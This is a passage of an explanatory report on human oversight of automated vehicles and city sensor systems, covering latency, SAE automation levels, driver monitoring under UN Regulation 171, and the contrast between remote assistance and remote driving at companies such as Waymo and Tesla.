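# Human oversight of AI systems that act on sensor data in real time, in vehicles and cities

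## How vehicles and city systems decide from sensor data, and where a person can act

An automated vehicle uses computers to do some or all of its driving, using data from cameras, radars and lidars (which measure distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses). In cities, some traffic lights change their timing based on data from detectors in the road, and some camera and microphone networks use software to detect wanted number plates or the sound of gunshots. All of these systems turn a stream of measurements into an action or a message that leads somebody to act, and many do so within seconds.

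Lawmakers and engineers often respond to worries about such systems by calling for human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the European Union's institutions, defines it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The EDPS considers oversight during operation potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. It adds that the person needs enough time to react, which matters a great deal on the road. The time available depends on how fast the system operates.

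### One decision of an automated vehicle

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes driving software as a chain of three stages called sense, plan and act. Suppose a driverless car approaches a delivery van that is blocking its lane, with a cyclist riding between them. In the sense stage, the software works out the car's position on a map. Perception software groups the laser points and pixels into objects and labels each one as a van, a cyclist or a kerb. A prediction module then estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. The most important estimate here is whether the cyclist will swing out around the van.

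Planning comes next. Behaviour planning chooses among manoeuvres such as waiting or overtaking. Path planning draws a line that avoids every object, and trajectory planning sets the car's speed at each point along it. In the act stage, a control module turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. By then new sensor data have arrived and the chain runs again, so overtaking involves many small decisions, any of which can cancel it.

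*AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (International Transport Forum, 2025) lists much the same functions among those that AI models perform in driving, and adds handling the vehicle's users. Some newer designs, called end-to-end, combine several of these steps in one neural network that turns camera images into a trajectory or a command. This can leave an engineer or a remote operator with fewer intermediate results to inspect.

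*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes the sensors of one full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle's lidar makes ten scans a second with 115,200 points in each, or about 1.15 million points a second. Its seven cameras each take between 42 and 120 images a second at 1920 by 1200 pixels, which makes at least 294 images, or about 677 million pixels, every second. Just passing data between the vehicle's programs took about 122 milliseconds on average with standard message software. The sensors delivered close to ten scans a second, but the program that computes the vehicle's position processed only 7.5.

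"Reaction time" can refer to either cycle time or end-to-end latency. Cycle time is the interval between one command and the next. End-to-end latency is the age of the sensor data behind a command when the command is issued, and it can be much longer than a cycle. *Beyond Planning* (2026) works with 20 cycles a second, which leaves 50 ms for all the processing in each cycle, and perception takes about 16 ms of that. *ADPerf* (2025) timed obstacle detection in Autoware and in Apollo, another driving system, and found that it slows as the number of detected objects rises. Detection is therefore slower at crowded junctions, where there is little time to react.

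*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added artificial delay to end-to-end driving networks and counted completed routes and collisions. With up to 100 ms of delay, the networks completed 92% to 100% of routes. At 150 ms, collisions rose sharply. At 200 ms, the networks completed at most about 8% of routes, and 83% to 100% of runs ended in collisions.

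That sharp drop in performance is specific to those networks and routes, and a different design can change where it occurs. In the tests of *Beyond Planning*, a network that held its last command between perception updates collapsed when the updates fell to five a second. The same network kept its driving score when a fast controller corrected the car between updates. On a real vehicle, *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DriveVA, a large driving model, took a median of 1.5 seconds from camera exposure to finished plan, against a deadline of 1.2 seconds. The model had met that deadline when the test covered only its computing time in a parked vehicle. A quoted "inference time" can therefore understate a system's delay, so the full time from sensor to plan is the figure to ask for.

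No person can review twenty commands a second, or even one every second and a half for hours on end. At this pace, people can influence steering and braking only by designing the system beforehand or by taking control away from the software.

### Traffic signals and camera alerts

A signal controller works through phases, each of which gives green to one set of movements and ends with a yellow light and usually a short all-red pause. On a fixed timetable, engineers choose the length of every phase in advance. Under adaptive signal control, software sets the length and order of the phases from live detector data, so it can hold a green for a late group of cars or skip a turn lane with nobody in it. These choices come seconds apart, far more slowly than a car's, but a city with a thousand junctions still has too many of them for a person to approve one by one. Engineers instead limit the software's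 choices by fixing a shortest and longest green and a minimum time for pedestrians to cross.

Signal cabinets also commonly contain a separate device that switches the junction to flashing lights if it detects two conflicting greens. This is a simple runtime monitor, a separate check that overrides a complex system when that system's output would break a fixed safety rule. The device has the advantage of needing no information about traffic.

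The output of a camera network is an alert, a message that the system may have found a person, vehicle, weapon or gunshot of interest. Software scans the frames, gives each possible match a score, and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. A camera that takes 25 frames a second produces 2.16 million frames a day. If the software raised one false alert in every million frames, 500 such cameras would send about 1,080 false alerts a day. A lower threshold would catch more of the real cases but also raise more false alerts.

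An officer or an official has to act on the alert before anyone is stopped. This gives them a chance to use their own judgment, which an emergency manoeuvre does not, though they might not take it.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Most engineers and many regulators describe vehicle automation using terms from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries, sorts driving automation into six levels according to what the person and the system are each responsible for while a feature is on.

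| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Either steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and correct the system at once |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all of the driving within its operating conditions | Stay ready to take over on request or after an evident failure |
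| 4 | High driving automation | Does all of the driving within its operating conditions, and brings the vehicle to a safe stop by itself | Nothing |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The same, wherever a typically skilled person could drive | Nothing |

SAE calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support" and reserves "driver assistance" for Level 1, though in everyday use that term covers both. The systems that raise hard questions about supervision are mostly Level 2, because they steer, brake and accelerate while a person remains the driver and must watch the road. SAE tells drivers that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering" in its chart for the public, which Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) printed. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software together form an automated driving system, which does all of the driving within stated conditions without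 a person having to watch the road. Automatic emergency braking is outside SAE's levels because it acts for a moment and then leaves the driving to whoever was doing it.

A driving system's operating conditions, which engineers call its "operational design domain", are the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the manufacturer designed it. One of SAE's examples is a system for slow traffic on motorway-type roads in fair weather with good lane markings. When a vehicle leaves its operating conditions or a part fails, a Level 3 system issues a request to intervene to the person in the seat, and must be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" while the person responds. A takeover is when a person resumes driving from the system, whether or not the system requested it. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help. SAE uses this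 term for a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot go on. The vehicle may park on the shoulder or stop in its lane, with very different consequences for the traffic behind it.

SAE is explicit that its levels record what the designer intends. They show what the system needs from a person but are not evidence that people provide it. For example, a person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the one who is supposed to take over, and a driver who neglects the road in a Level 1 car is still the driver.

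A person may have to wait longer to take over from a more automated system. A Level 3 system has to hand over the driving when the person asks, but a Level 4 system may delay if a sudden change of driver could cause a crash, for example in a tight curve or in a convoy with small gaps. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international version of the standard, is now listed as "to be revised", so some of the boundaries between levels may change.

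When nobody in the vehicle can take over, the person who can act may be far away. In remote assistance, that person sends information or advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself. For instance, they might tell it that the object ahead is an empty bag and that it may proceed. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two by where the vehicle's software uses the person's input. The person is assisting if the input is used at the sense or plan stage, and driving if it goes to the act stage, to the controllers or the actuators. The distinction doesn't depend on the equipment the person uses. A remote worker could turn a steering wheel just to show which way round an obstacle looks clear, and the software could treat that as a hint.

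Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its staff can only advise, and that a truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if it gets no answer. Tesla's letter to the senator says its staff may also drive a robotaxi directly as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph.

### In the loop, on the loop, and before the system runs

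People who write about oversight often describe the human's position relative to a "loop", the repeated cycle from sensing to action. A person in the loop must approve each act before it happens. An officer who has to confirm a match before an arrest is in the loop, and so is a remote assistant if the vehicle stands still until the assistant releases it. A person on the loop watches while the system acts and can step in, like the driver of a Level 2 car or an operator in a traffic control room.

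If the person is asleep, busy or cut off, a system with a human in the loop does not act, while a system with a human on the loop carries on. A human in the loop is therefore the stronger safeguard where waiting is harmless, but is close to useless where waiting is dangerous, as when a car should be braking.

Other people control only design, rules and deployment, and do not intervene while the system is making a decision. They set the maximum length of a green light or a vehicle's top speed, choose an alert threshold, and decide whether a service may open in a city. One of their main tools is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A single robotaxi can involve all three positions at once. Engineers have set its limits, a remote assistant may have to approve an unusual detour, and a passenger may have a control for ordering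 it to stop.

A person who has a role in this scheme may still have little influence. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss or discount evidence against it, can make an approval step ineffective even if it looks strict on paper. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated. It calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Lawyers and philosophers ask for more than this. They call their standard meaningful human control, and it requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its outcomes trace back to a person able to answer for them.

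### How far a car travels while a person responds

A car at 100 km/h travels 27.8 metres a second, or 2.8 metres in one planning cycle of 0.1 seconds. If its plan relied on data 1.5 seconds old, as DriveVA's plans do, the car would have moved 42 metres since the data was recorded.

The link to a remote person adds its own delay. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of 150 ms between its vehicles and its US centres and 250 ms for its staff abroad. At 250 ms each way, a round trip takes half a second, in which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels about 14 metres, and the person's thinking time adds to that. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, collected similar figures from other companies, with self-reported one-way averages from 100 to about 300 ms and a worst case of 500 ms. The office cites research in which 300 ms was enough to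 make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The distance travelled during a delay also depends on speed, which may explain Tesla's 10 mph cap. At that speed, a vehicle moves only 2.2 metres in half a second.

A takeover takes longer. Assume five seconds, a round number for the arithmetic (measured times vary widely with the person and the situation). The car covers 139 metres before anyone has control of it, and it still has to stop. The distance from the first sign of danger to standstill is

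d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking. With braking of 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, the second term is 55 metres. A system that responds in 0.1 seconds stops in 58 metres, and a person who needs five seconds stops in 194. If an obstacle comes into view 80 metres ahead, the first car stops with room to spare. The second reaches the obstacle after 2.9 seconds, if the software has done nothing in the meantime, and the person has not yet touched the brake.

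This table extends the same comparison to slower kinds of human action. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the distances assume the car keeps going at 100 km/h.

| Who acts | Time before the act takes effect | Distance meanwhile | Decisions within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's software | 0.05 to 0.1 s a cycle | 1.4 to 2.8 m | Steering corrections, emergency braking |
| A person in the driver's seat (takeover) | Seconds; 5 s in the example | 139 m | A fault or a change of conditions with some warning |
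| A remote assistant | Seconds to tens of seconds; say 20 s | 556 m | A blocked lane or an unclear object, if the vehicle can wait |
| A control room | Minutes; say 5 min | 8.3 km | Suspending a service, changing a signal plan, sending a crew |
| Manufacturers, regulators, legislators | Months | Everything the fleet drives until then | Recalls, permits, laws |

Remote advice spans two time scales. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey gives the average time from request to answer, including time to think, only as "a matter of seconds". A confusing scene or a queue of requests could plausibly stretch it to tens of seconds. Waymo also states that its vehicles resolve most requests themselves before an answer arrives, and that it did not design the requests to help avoid collisions. The advice is usable because the vehicle can wait for it, and a well-behaved vehicle would slow down or stop before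 covering the distance in that row.

SAE, following the psychologist John Michon, divides driving into three kinds of effort, which fit the table. Operational effort covers split-second actions, such as correcting the steering to stay in a lane or swerving around a sudden obstacle. Tactical effort covers overtaking, changing lanes and choosing a speed. Strategic effort covers deciding whether, when and where to travel. A remote person cannot realistically control operational effort, but has some control over tactical effort and enough time to discuss strategic decisions in a meeting.

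To improve the outcome, a person who acts in time must also do something the machine would not have done, and be right more often than wrong. More time does not guarantee better judgment. An official with six months to study a permit may fail to foresee the one street layout that matters, while a driver with four seconds sometimes sees what the sensors missed. Slow decisions also have wider effects, since a recall alters every later journey of a fleet and a takeover alters a single trip. At which of these time scales does a person change the outcome, and for which decisions?

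## The case for a person who watches all the time

One form of oversight is to have a driver watch the road for the whole journey, as Level 2 systems require, and correct the software's mistakes within seconds.

People want the watcher for different reasons. Some think a person understands things the software does not, such as a police officer's wave or a child about to chase a ball. Others see the person as temporary protection while engineers find the software's faults. Regulators also want someone who already has a driver's legal duties.

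Tesla makes the best-known product of this kind. Its system drives in cities as well as on motorways, changes lanes without the driver's approval and stops at traffic lights. Tesla writes in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the owner's manual, "You are driving Model 3 at all times." It lists construction zones, complex junctions and narrow roads with oncoming cars as places where the driver may have to step in, and warns drivers never to assume that the car will stop at a junction. New users had to click past a message that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", according to InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers*. These warnings show that Tesla expects errors and relies on a person to catch them, though they may also help the company in a lawsuit.

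Companies that want to remove the driver also start with a person behind the wheel. Waymo and Zoox, which both run robotaxis, put trained specialists in the driver's seat when they test in a new city. Tesla told California's utilities regulator that its robotaxi service relies on human drivers in the car as well as remote operators (Thubron, *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*).

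Trained watchers can step in before the software fails. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a study by Chu and colleagues of 26 safety drivers, who learnt from experience and from each other where the software went wrong, and steered, braked or took over early. This supports having a watcher to protect the public while the software matures. Mukherjee and colleagues, however, conclude that the drivers were absorbing the risks of defective software, and that such workarounds can hide design flaws from the manufacturer. A test driver's early takeover therefore helps improve the software only if somebody records why it happened.

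Some unions want a person in the vehicle at all times. The Teamsters, a North American union that represents many truck drivers, backed California bills to require a human safety operator in driverless trucks over 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed such bills in 2023 and 2024. The union's safety argument may be right even though it also has jobs to protect. A person in the cab can also set out warning triangles or speak to the police after a crash, which a remote worker can't do.

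In law, a car full of software still has a driver if a person is watching all the time. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) states this most clearly. It comes from UNECE, the United Nations commission whose vehicle rules many countries apply, and sets approval rules for driver control assistance systems, UNECE's name for Level 2 systems. Under the regulation, the driver remains responsible even when the system starts a manoeuvre. The regulation also acknowledges that these systems may be unable to follow every country's traffic rules when they change lanes or turn, but says the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". "Deemed" means that the law assumes the driver will compensate, whether or not a particular driver does.

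### How a car checks that its driver is watching

The older method checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. A sensor in the steering system measures torque, the twisting force a hand applies. If the sensor detects no force for a while, the car prompts the driver to hold the wheel. This method is cheap, but a hand on the wheel doesn't show where the driver is looking, and a weight hung on the wheel can imitate a hand. Mukherjee and colleagues describe 103 interviews that Nordhoff and colleagues held with Tesla users about their driving. Some users found the hands-on-wheel check easy to get round, and others misunderstood it.

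The newer method uses a camera that faces the driver. Software finds the head and eyes in each image, estimates the direction of the gaze and works out whether the driver is looking at the road, a mirror, a screen or their lap. A timer runs while the driver is looking at something irrelevant to driving. If the camera can't see the eyes, the software can use the position of the head instead.

Tesla has moved from the first method towards the second. An older Model S edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. In 2024 the company made the cabin camera its main check, according to the release note in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*. The Model 3 manual describes the present sequence:

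1. The camera checks that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take over.
2. If the driver repeatedly looks away, the screen displays a warning. If the camera can't see the driver's hands and arms, the car periodically asks for a light turn of the wheel.
3. If the driver keeps ignoring these prompts, the warnings escalate.
4. The car then disables the system for the rest of the drive and tells the driver to steer.
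5. If the driver still doesn't steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.

Tesla counts each lockout as a "strikeout" and suspends the system for a week after five. A strikeout expires after three and a half days without another. Unlike a chime alone, the penalty gives drivers a reason to pay attention on later trips.

UNECE acknowledges that a monitoring system can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver is paying attention to the road. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the main safeguard for hands-off driving is nevertheless a check that the driver is looking ahead. This is a serious objection, because a driver who looks ahead while thinking about something else will pass the check. But the cameras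 are still valuable because they catch drivers who are asleep or reading a phone.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

The original regulation took effect on 22 September 2024. It requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The system may start only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the monitoring is working. The driver must be able to override it at any time by applying no more than 50 newtons of force to the wheel, roughly the weight of five kilograms. Cars with such a system must also have automatic emergency braking.

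Above 10 km/h, the regulation sets a maximum time for each step after the driver looks away. The distances in the table assume a steady 100 km/h.

| What the car must do | Latest time after the driver looks away | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the driver to look at the road | 5 s | 139 m |
| Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 222 m |
| Tell the driver to take control at once | 13 s | 361 m |
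| Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 18 s | 500 m |

Manufacturers may warn drivers sooner or skip steps. The limits on taking hands off the wheel are looser. The car must prompt the driver to put their hands back after five seconds, or ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road, and must add sound or vibration within another ten seconds. If the driver twice fails to respond to these warnings and the car begins to stop itself each time, the manufacturer must block the system until the car is restarted.

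The driver must look back at something relevant to driving for at least 200 milliseconds to count as watching again. UNECE requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances away, because a driver could otherwise keep resetting the timer.

These limits help detect a driver who has stopped supervising, but they do little to protect against a single badly timed glance. At 100 km/h, a driver could hit an obstacle 80 metres ahead without having looked away long enough to trigger the first warning. The driver then depends on the car to brake by itself.

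UNECE has since loosened what the car may do. A first series of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, according to the United Nations (2025). In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles backed a draft second series that would let cars start manoeuvres without the driver's confirmation on all roads. Previously, they could do so only on motorways, according to DonanımHaber's *Tesla FSD için Avrupa’da kritik aşamaya geçiliyor*. The draft would let drivers take their hands off the wheel only on motorways, and it would strengthen driver monitoring. The working party sent it to a vote in June 2026, and DonanımHaber expected it to apply from January 2027 if it passed.

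According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway's delegate welcomed the stronger monitoring but thought the new permissions might bring assistance too close to automated driving. China's delegate asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The head of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies. That explains the frequent amendments but does not answer China's question. By May the working party was also discussing "highway-like" roads, and Norway asked what safety benefit the new category would bring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*.

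### Tesla's system in Europe

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's system in April 2026 after 18 months of testing. In October, after criticism from Germany's transport ministry, Tesla renamed the system in Europe from "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to Tesla Assisted Driving. It also cut the maximum speed drivers could set from 50% over the speed limit to 10% over. Italy became the twelfth European country to permit the system, according to Cook's *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote*.

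An EU committee may vote on approving the system on 15 December 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany has promised its support, while France has said it will not authorise the system as it stands. The Danish road authority says that if the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, and the national approvals based on it would lapse too.

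In June the Dutch reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system, or about 600 kilometres per car, "without any relevant incidents". Dutch roads see very roughly one death per 200 million vehicle-kilometres, so there would probably be no deaths in 24 million kilometres even if the system were no safer than ordinary driving. The figure is mildly reassuring about frequent, obvious failures but provides almost no evidence about rare, severe ones.

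The RDW has since approved stricter monitoring, with earlier warnings and a requirement to hold the wheel above 130 km/h, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. A driver who is distracted during a manoeuvre now gets a full violation. In the United States, by contrast, Tesla recently relaxed its reminders to drivers. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders in November 2025 that the company would effectively allow texting at the wheel within a month or two, although 49 states ban it. This seems to conflict with Tesla's manual, which tells drivers not to use handheld devices while the system is on. If the software is acceptable because a person is watching, a company can't justify relaxing the watching without showing that the software has improved enough to make up for it.

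### Level 3 lets the driver look away

The driver has less to do at Level 3, or conditional automation, than at Level 2. Until the system requests a takeover, the driver may watch a film, but can't sleep or move to the back seat.

A separate rule, UN Regulation 157, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. When the system needs the driver to take over, it must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop, though a severe fault can shorten this. At 100 km/h, a car travels 278 metres in ten seconds. A Level 2 driver may get no warning, because noticing the problem is part of the driver's job.

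The extra time comes with narrower operating conditions. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 for slow motorway traffic, at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. BMW followed with a 60 km/h system in 2024. In December 2025 China approved two Level 3 models for specified roads, one limited to 50 km/h and the other to 80 km/h. A month later Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class, and it has put more effort into supervised systems that also work in cities. Customers may prefer a supervised system that works almost everywhere to one that lets them watch a film in a traffic jam.

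More Level 3 approvals may follow. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first worldwide regulation for automated driving systems, which requires a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, responded in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the user shouldn't become responsible while an automated system is driving. It also wants clear rules for the "fallback user", the person who must be ready to take over.

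People who favour constant watching reasonably worry that a Level 3 driver who looks up from a film has to work out what is happening before doing anything useful, and that the system can only prompt the driver to help with problems it has detected. But Level 2 also looks weak in this comparison, because its manufacturers can leave to the driver the ten seconds that a Level 3 car must be able to handle without a watcher.

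### Why an inattentive watcher may still help

Supporters of the watcher don't have to claim that drivers pay attention all the time. An imperfect second check can still catch some of the first one's errors. Suppose the software makes *e* dangerous errors per million kilometres, the person misses a share *m* of them, and the person adds *f* new errors by, for example, grabbing the wheel for no reason. The number of dangerous errors left is

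r = e × m + f.

The watcher helps whenever the errors caught, e × (1 − m), outnumber the errors added. Take software that makes ten dangerous errors and a distracted driver who catches only three of them and adds one. Eight are left, which is still better than ten. (The numbers here and below are invented.)

In this argument, *m* must be the driver's miss rate at the moments when the software fails, which can be very different from the driver's average miss rate. If a driver misses 80% of hazards in low sun and 20% otherwise, and low sun makes up 5% of driving, the driver misses 23% of hazards on average. But if 90% of the software's errors happen in low sun, the driver misses 74% of all the software's errors. The driver is then a much weaker check than we would expect from the average, because glare impairs both the camera and the driver's eyes.

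People and software fail differently in some ways. Software doesn't get bored, and a person can recognise a situation that never appeared in the training data. But darkness, fog and glare hinder both, particularly in a car that relies on cameras. The US road-safety regulator is analysing low-visibility crashes involving Tesla's system.

UNECE warns that the better a system is, the more its driver will trust it and the less closely they will supervise it. Suppose the software improves from ten errors per million kilometres to one, while the share the driver misses rises from 30% to 90%. Ignoring any errors the driver adds, uncaught errors fall from 3 to 0.9, so the road is safer. But the driver now catches only 0.1 errors, down from seven, and even a few mistaken interventions could cancel the benefit of having them watch. This is a good reason to treat the watcher as a measure for immature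 software rather than a permanent one.

Removing the watcher from faulty software could make things worse, but even with a watcher, the software may be worse than an attentive person driving an ordinary car. If that person would make four dangerous errors per million kilometres, supervised software that leaves eight uncorrected is more dangerous. Tesla says that collisions are up to seven times less likely per kilometre with its system on, according to Auto Express' *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving tech finally approved for Europe, but not the UK*. But drivers may use the system on easier roads, which would make it look safer, and the figure reflects the software and driver together. To find out what the watcher contributes, researchers need to use takeover experiments and crash investigations to study how often people catch the software's errors in time.

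## The case for a vehicle that asks a remote person when it is unsure

A driver who supervises a Level 2 car has to notice the software's mistakes without much help from the software. With remote assistance, the software itself has to detect when it can't interpret a scene and then send a question to a person in an operations centre, so nobody there has to watch a screen for problems.

Waymo has defended this arrangement in the most detail. In its statement of 17 February 2026, it said that its remote staff respond to specific requests rather than continuously monitoring any vehicle, and that the driving system can use or reject their advice. The statement, written by an executive who is a former naval aviator, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight for its whole length. Zoox likewise told Senator Markey in a letter that its remote staff get involved only when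 a vehicle sends them a request, although it also said that they monitor the fleet.

A person who has just received a question has a reason to pay attention, which a driver on an uneventful motorway may not. At Waymo, the exchange typically lasts seconds, and the person is then free to take a request from another vehicle. The questions can also suit human strengths. A person may see at a glance that a road crew has left a traffic cone in the wrong place, even though software measures the distance to the cone far better.

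Supporters expect the need for help to shrink. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that it can turn plans its staff have reviewed into training data. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions dealt with unusual stationary obstacles, and now about 6% do. The drop is consistent with the software getting better at going round obstacles, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common, and Motional gave no totals.

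According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests reveals little about its system, because the vehicle resolves most of them before a person answers. Futurism reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, suspects the numbers would show "how not-capable these systems really are". Outsiders can't tell who is right without the figures.

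### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The software detects the cones but can't determine with confidence which lane they close, so it sends a request, which Waymo's system passes to an available agent certified for that kind of question. The software may send a request even when it could continue with confidence. Motional is more cautious, and its vehicles usually stop or slow to a crawl before sending a request.

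The agent sees live video from the vehicle's exterior cameras, next to a 3D picture of what the software perceives. Comparing the two can reveal an object that the software has missed or mislabelled. The agent can also rewind the video, which helps if a passing lorry has just hidden the cones. Zoox's tool also shows the vehicle's planned next action.

In the simplest case, the vehicle asks which lane is closed and the remote person answers. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) lists four kinds of remote assistance, which differ in how much of the planning the person does.

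| Kind of assistance | What the person provides | What the software still does |
|---|---|---|
| Perception modification | A label or a yes or no, such as "that is a shadow" | Chooses the manoeuvre, path and speed |
| Collaborative path planning | A choice among possible paths | Works out the details and the timing |
| Waypoint guidance | Points for the vehicle to pass through | Joins the points into a path and sets the speed |
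| Trajectory guidance | A path with a speed along it | Follows the path and checks for collisions |

Waymo's agents can mark a lane as closed, ask the vehicle to use a certain lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. Motional's staff mostly approve the vehicle's own plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. At May Mobility, a driverless-vehicle company in Michigan, staff approve plans that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

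The vehicle's sensors keep working while the person thinks, and the software checks the person's answer against the latest data. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a video in which an agent has suggested a route, but the vehicle waits because a cyclist is about to enter that route. Once the road clears, the vehicle reverses to make space. The agent then suggests rejoining the road, and the vehicle does. The check is most convincing in a case like this, because the software detects cyclists well whether or not it understood the original scene.

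Waymo says its vehicle will look for a safe place to pull over if no answer comes because the connection is poor. Zoox, Nuro and Motional also say their vehicles can reach a safe state without remote help. Markey's office objects that this assumes a confused vehicle can find a safe stopping place on its own. A Motional vehicle that staff can't free remotely stays where it is until a field crew arrives, and Waymo also sends people to collect stranded cars. A stopped car may block a lane or a fire engine, and this risk grows if many cars stop at once.

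### When a remote person does the driving

Remote assistance can't help much if the software is unable to carry out the answer. Some companies therefore allow remote driving as well.

According to Tesla's letter, its remote staff may first give advice, change the vehicle's path or destination, restart its computer, or "nudge" it a short way forwards or backwards. If everything else has failed, they may take direct control within low speed limits set by Tesla, after the software checks the connection and the vehicle's condition. Tesla says this is meant to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it, which is sensible if the car would otherwise sit in a junction for half an hour. Baidu's robotaxis in China also launched with remote operators who could take control, according to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025).

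Hans and Walter argue that companies often choose remote assistance for the wrong reasons. They choose it because it fits easily into existing software and is simpler to build in-house, but it may not suit the roads where the vehicle works. Their example is a driverless lorry that travels between two depots, mostly by motorway. If the lane markings disappear for several miles, a remote driver could take over while the lorry is moving and drive it until they resume. An assistant can give the software information about one spot but can't drive in its place for miles. The lorry would also have to stop before the assistant could help, possibly in the middle of roadworks.

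Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and the paper compares remote driving with remote assistance by reasoning through cases, not by testing them. Its claim that assistance has to start from a standstill doesn't fit Waymo's account, in which the vehicle can keep driving while it waits for an answer. Its point about long gaps is stronger, but a remote driver needs a fast, unbroken connection for the whole gap, while an assisted vehicle needs one only long enough to get an answer. Hans and Walter accept that assistance is more robust where the network is weak.

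### Where assistance ends and driving begins

Whether a remote person is driving or advising matters because a driver has legal duties that an adviser may not have. Shi and colleagues treat the person as an adviser if the vehicle's software uses their input to sense or plan, and as a driver if the input goes straight to the controls.

Waymo's tool for emergencies is a borderline case. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States could prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says that it has never used the tool outside training and that its staff can't drive a car remotely. Under the proposal, the agent would be assisting if the prompt went to the planning software, which works out the movement and can reject the prompt, but driving, even at that speed, if the speed and steering angle went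 directly to the controllers. The fixed angles make the tool look rather like driving, but the answer depends on how the software is designed.

The definition is precise but hard to apply from outside. A police officer or judge can see what a person pressed and how the car moved, but not which module received the signal. It is also unclear how the definition would apply to an end-to-end network, which may have no separate planning stage.

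Waymo commissioned an audit from TÜV SÜD, a certification company, which visited one of Waymo's centres in 2025 and confirmed that its practices met an industry guide to remote assistance. A consortium of automated-vehicle companies wrote that guide, so the audit is evidence that Waymo follows the industry's definition of remote assistance. But the dispute is largely about whether that definition is right.

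Shi and colleagues also identify a kind of advice that undermines the vehicle's own check. If the software has detected an object in its lane and an assistant tells it that the area is clear to drive through, the software may have to ignore the object to follow the advice. It may then be unable to avoid a collision reliably. Shi and colleagues treat this as sending the vehicle outside its operating conditions, and they say that the assistant must then monitor it continuously. Some of the questions where a person is most useful therefore still require continuous monitoring.

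### Germany's technical supervisor

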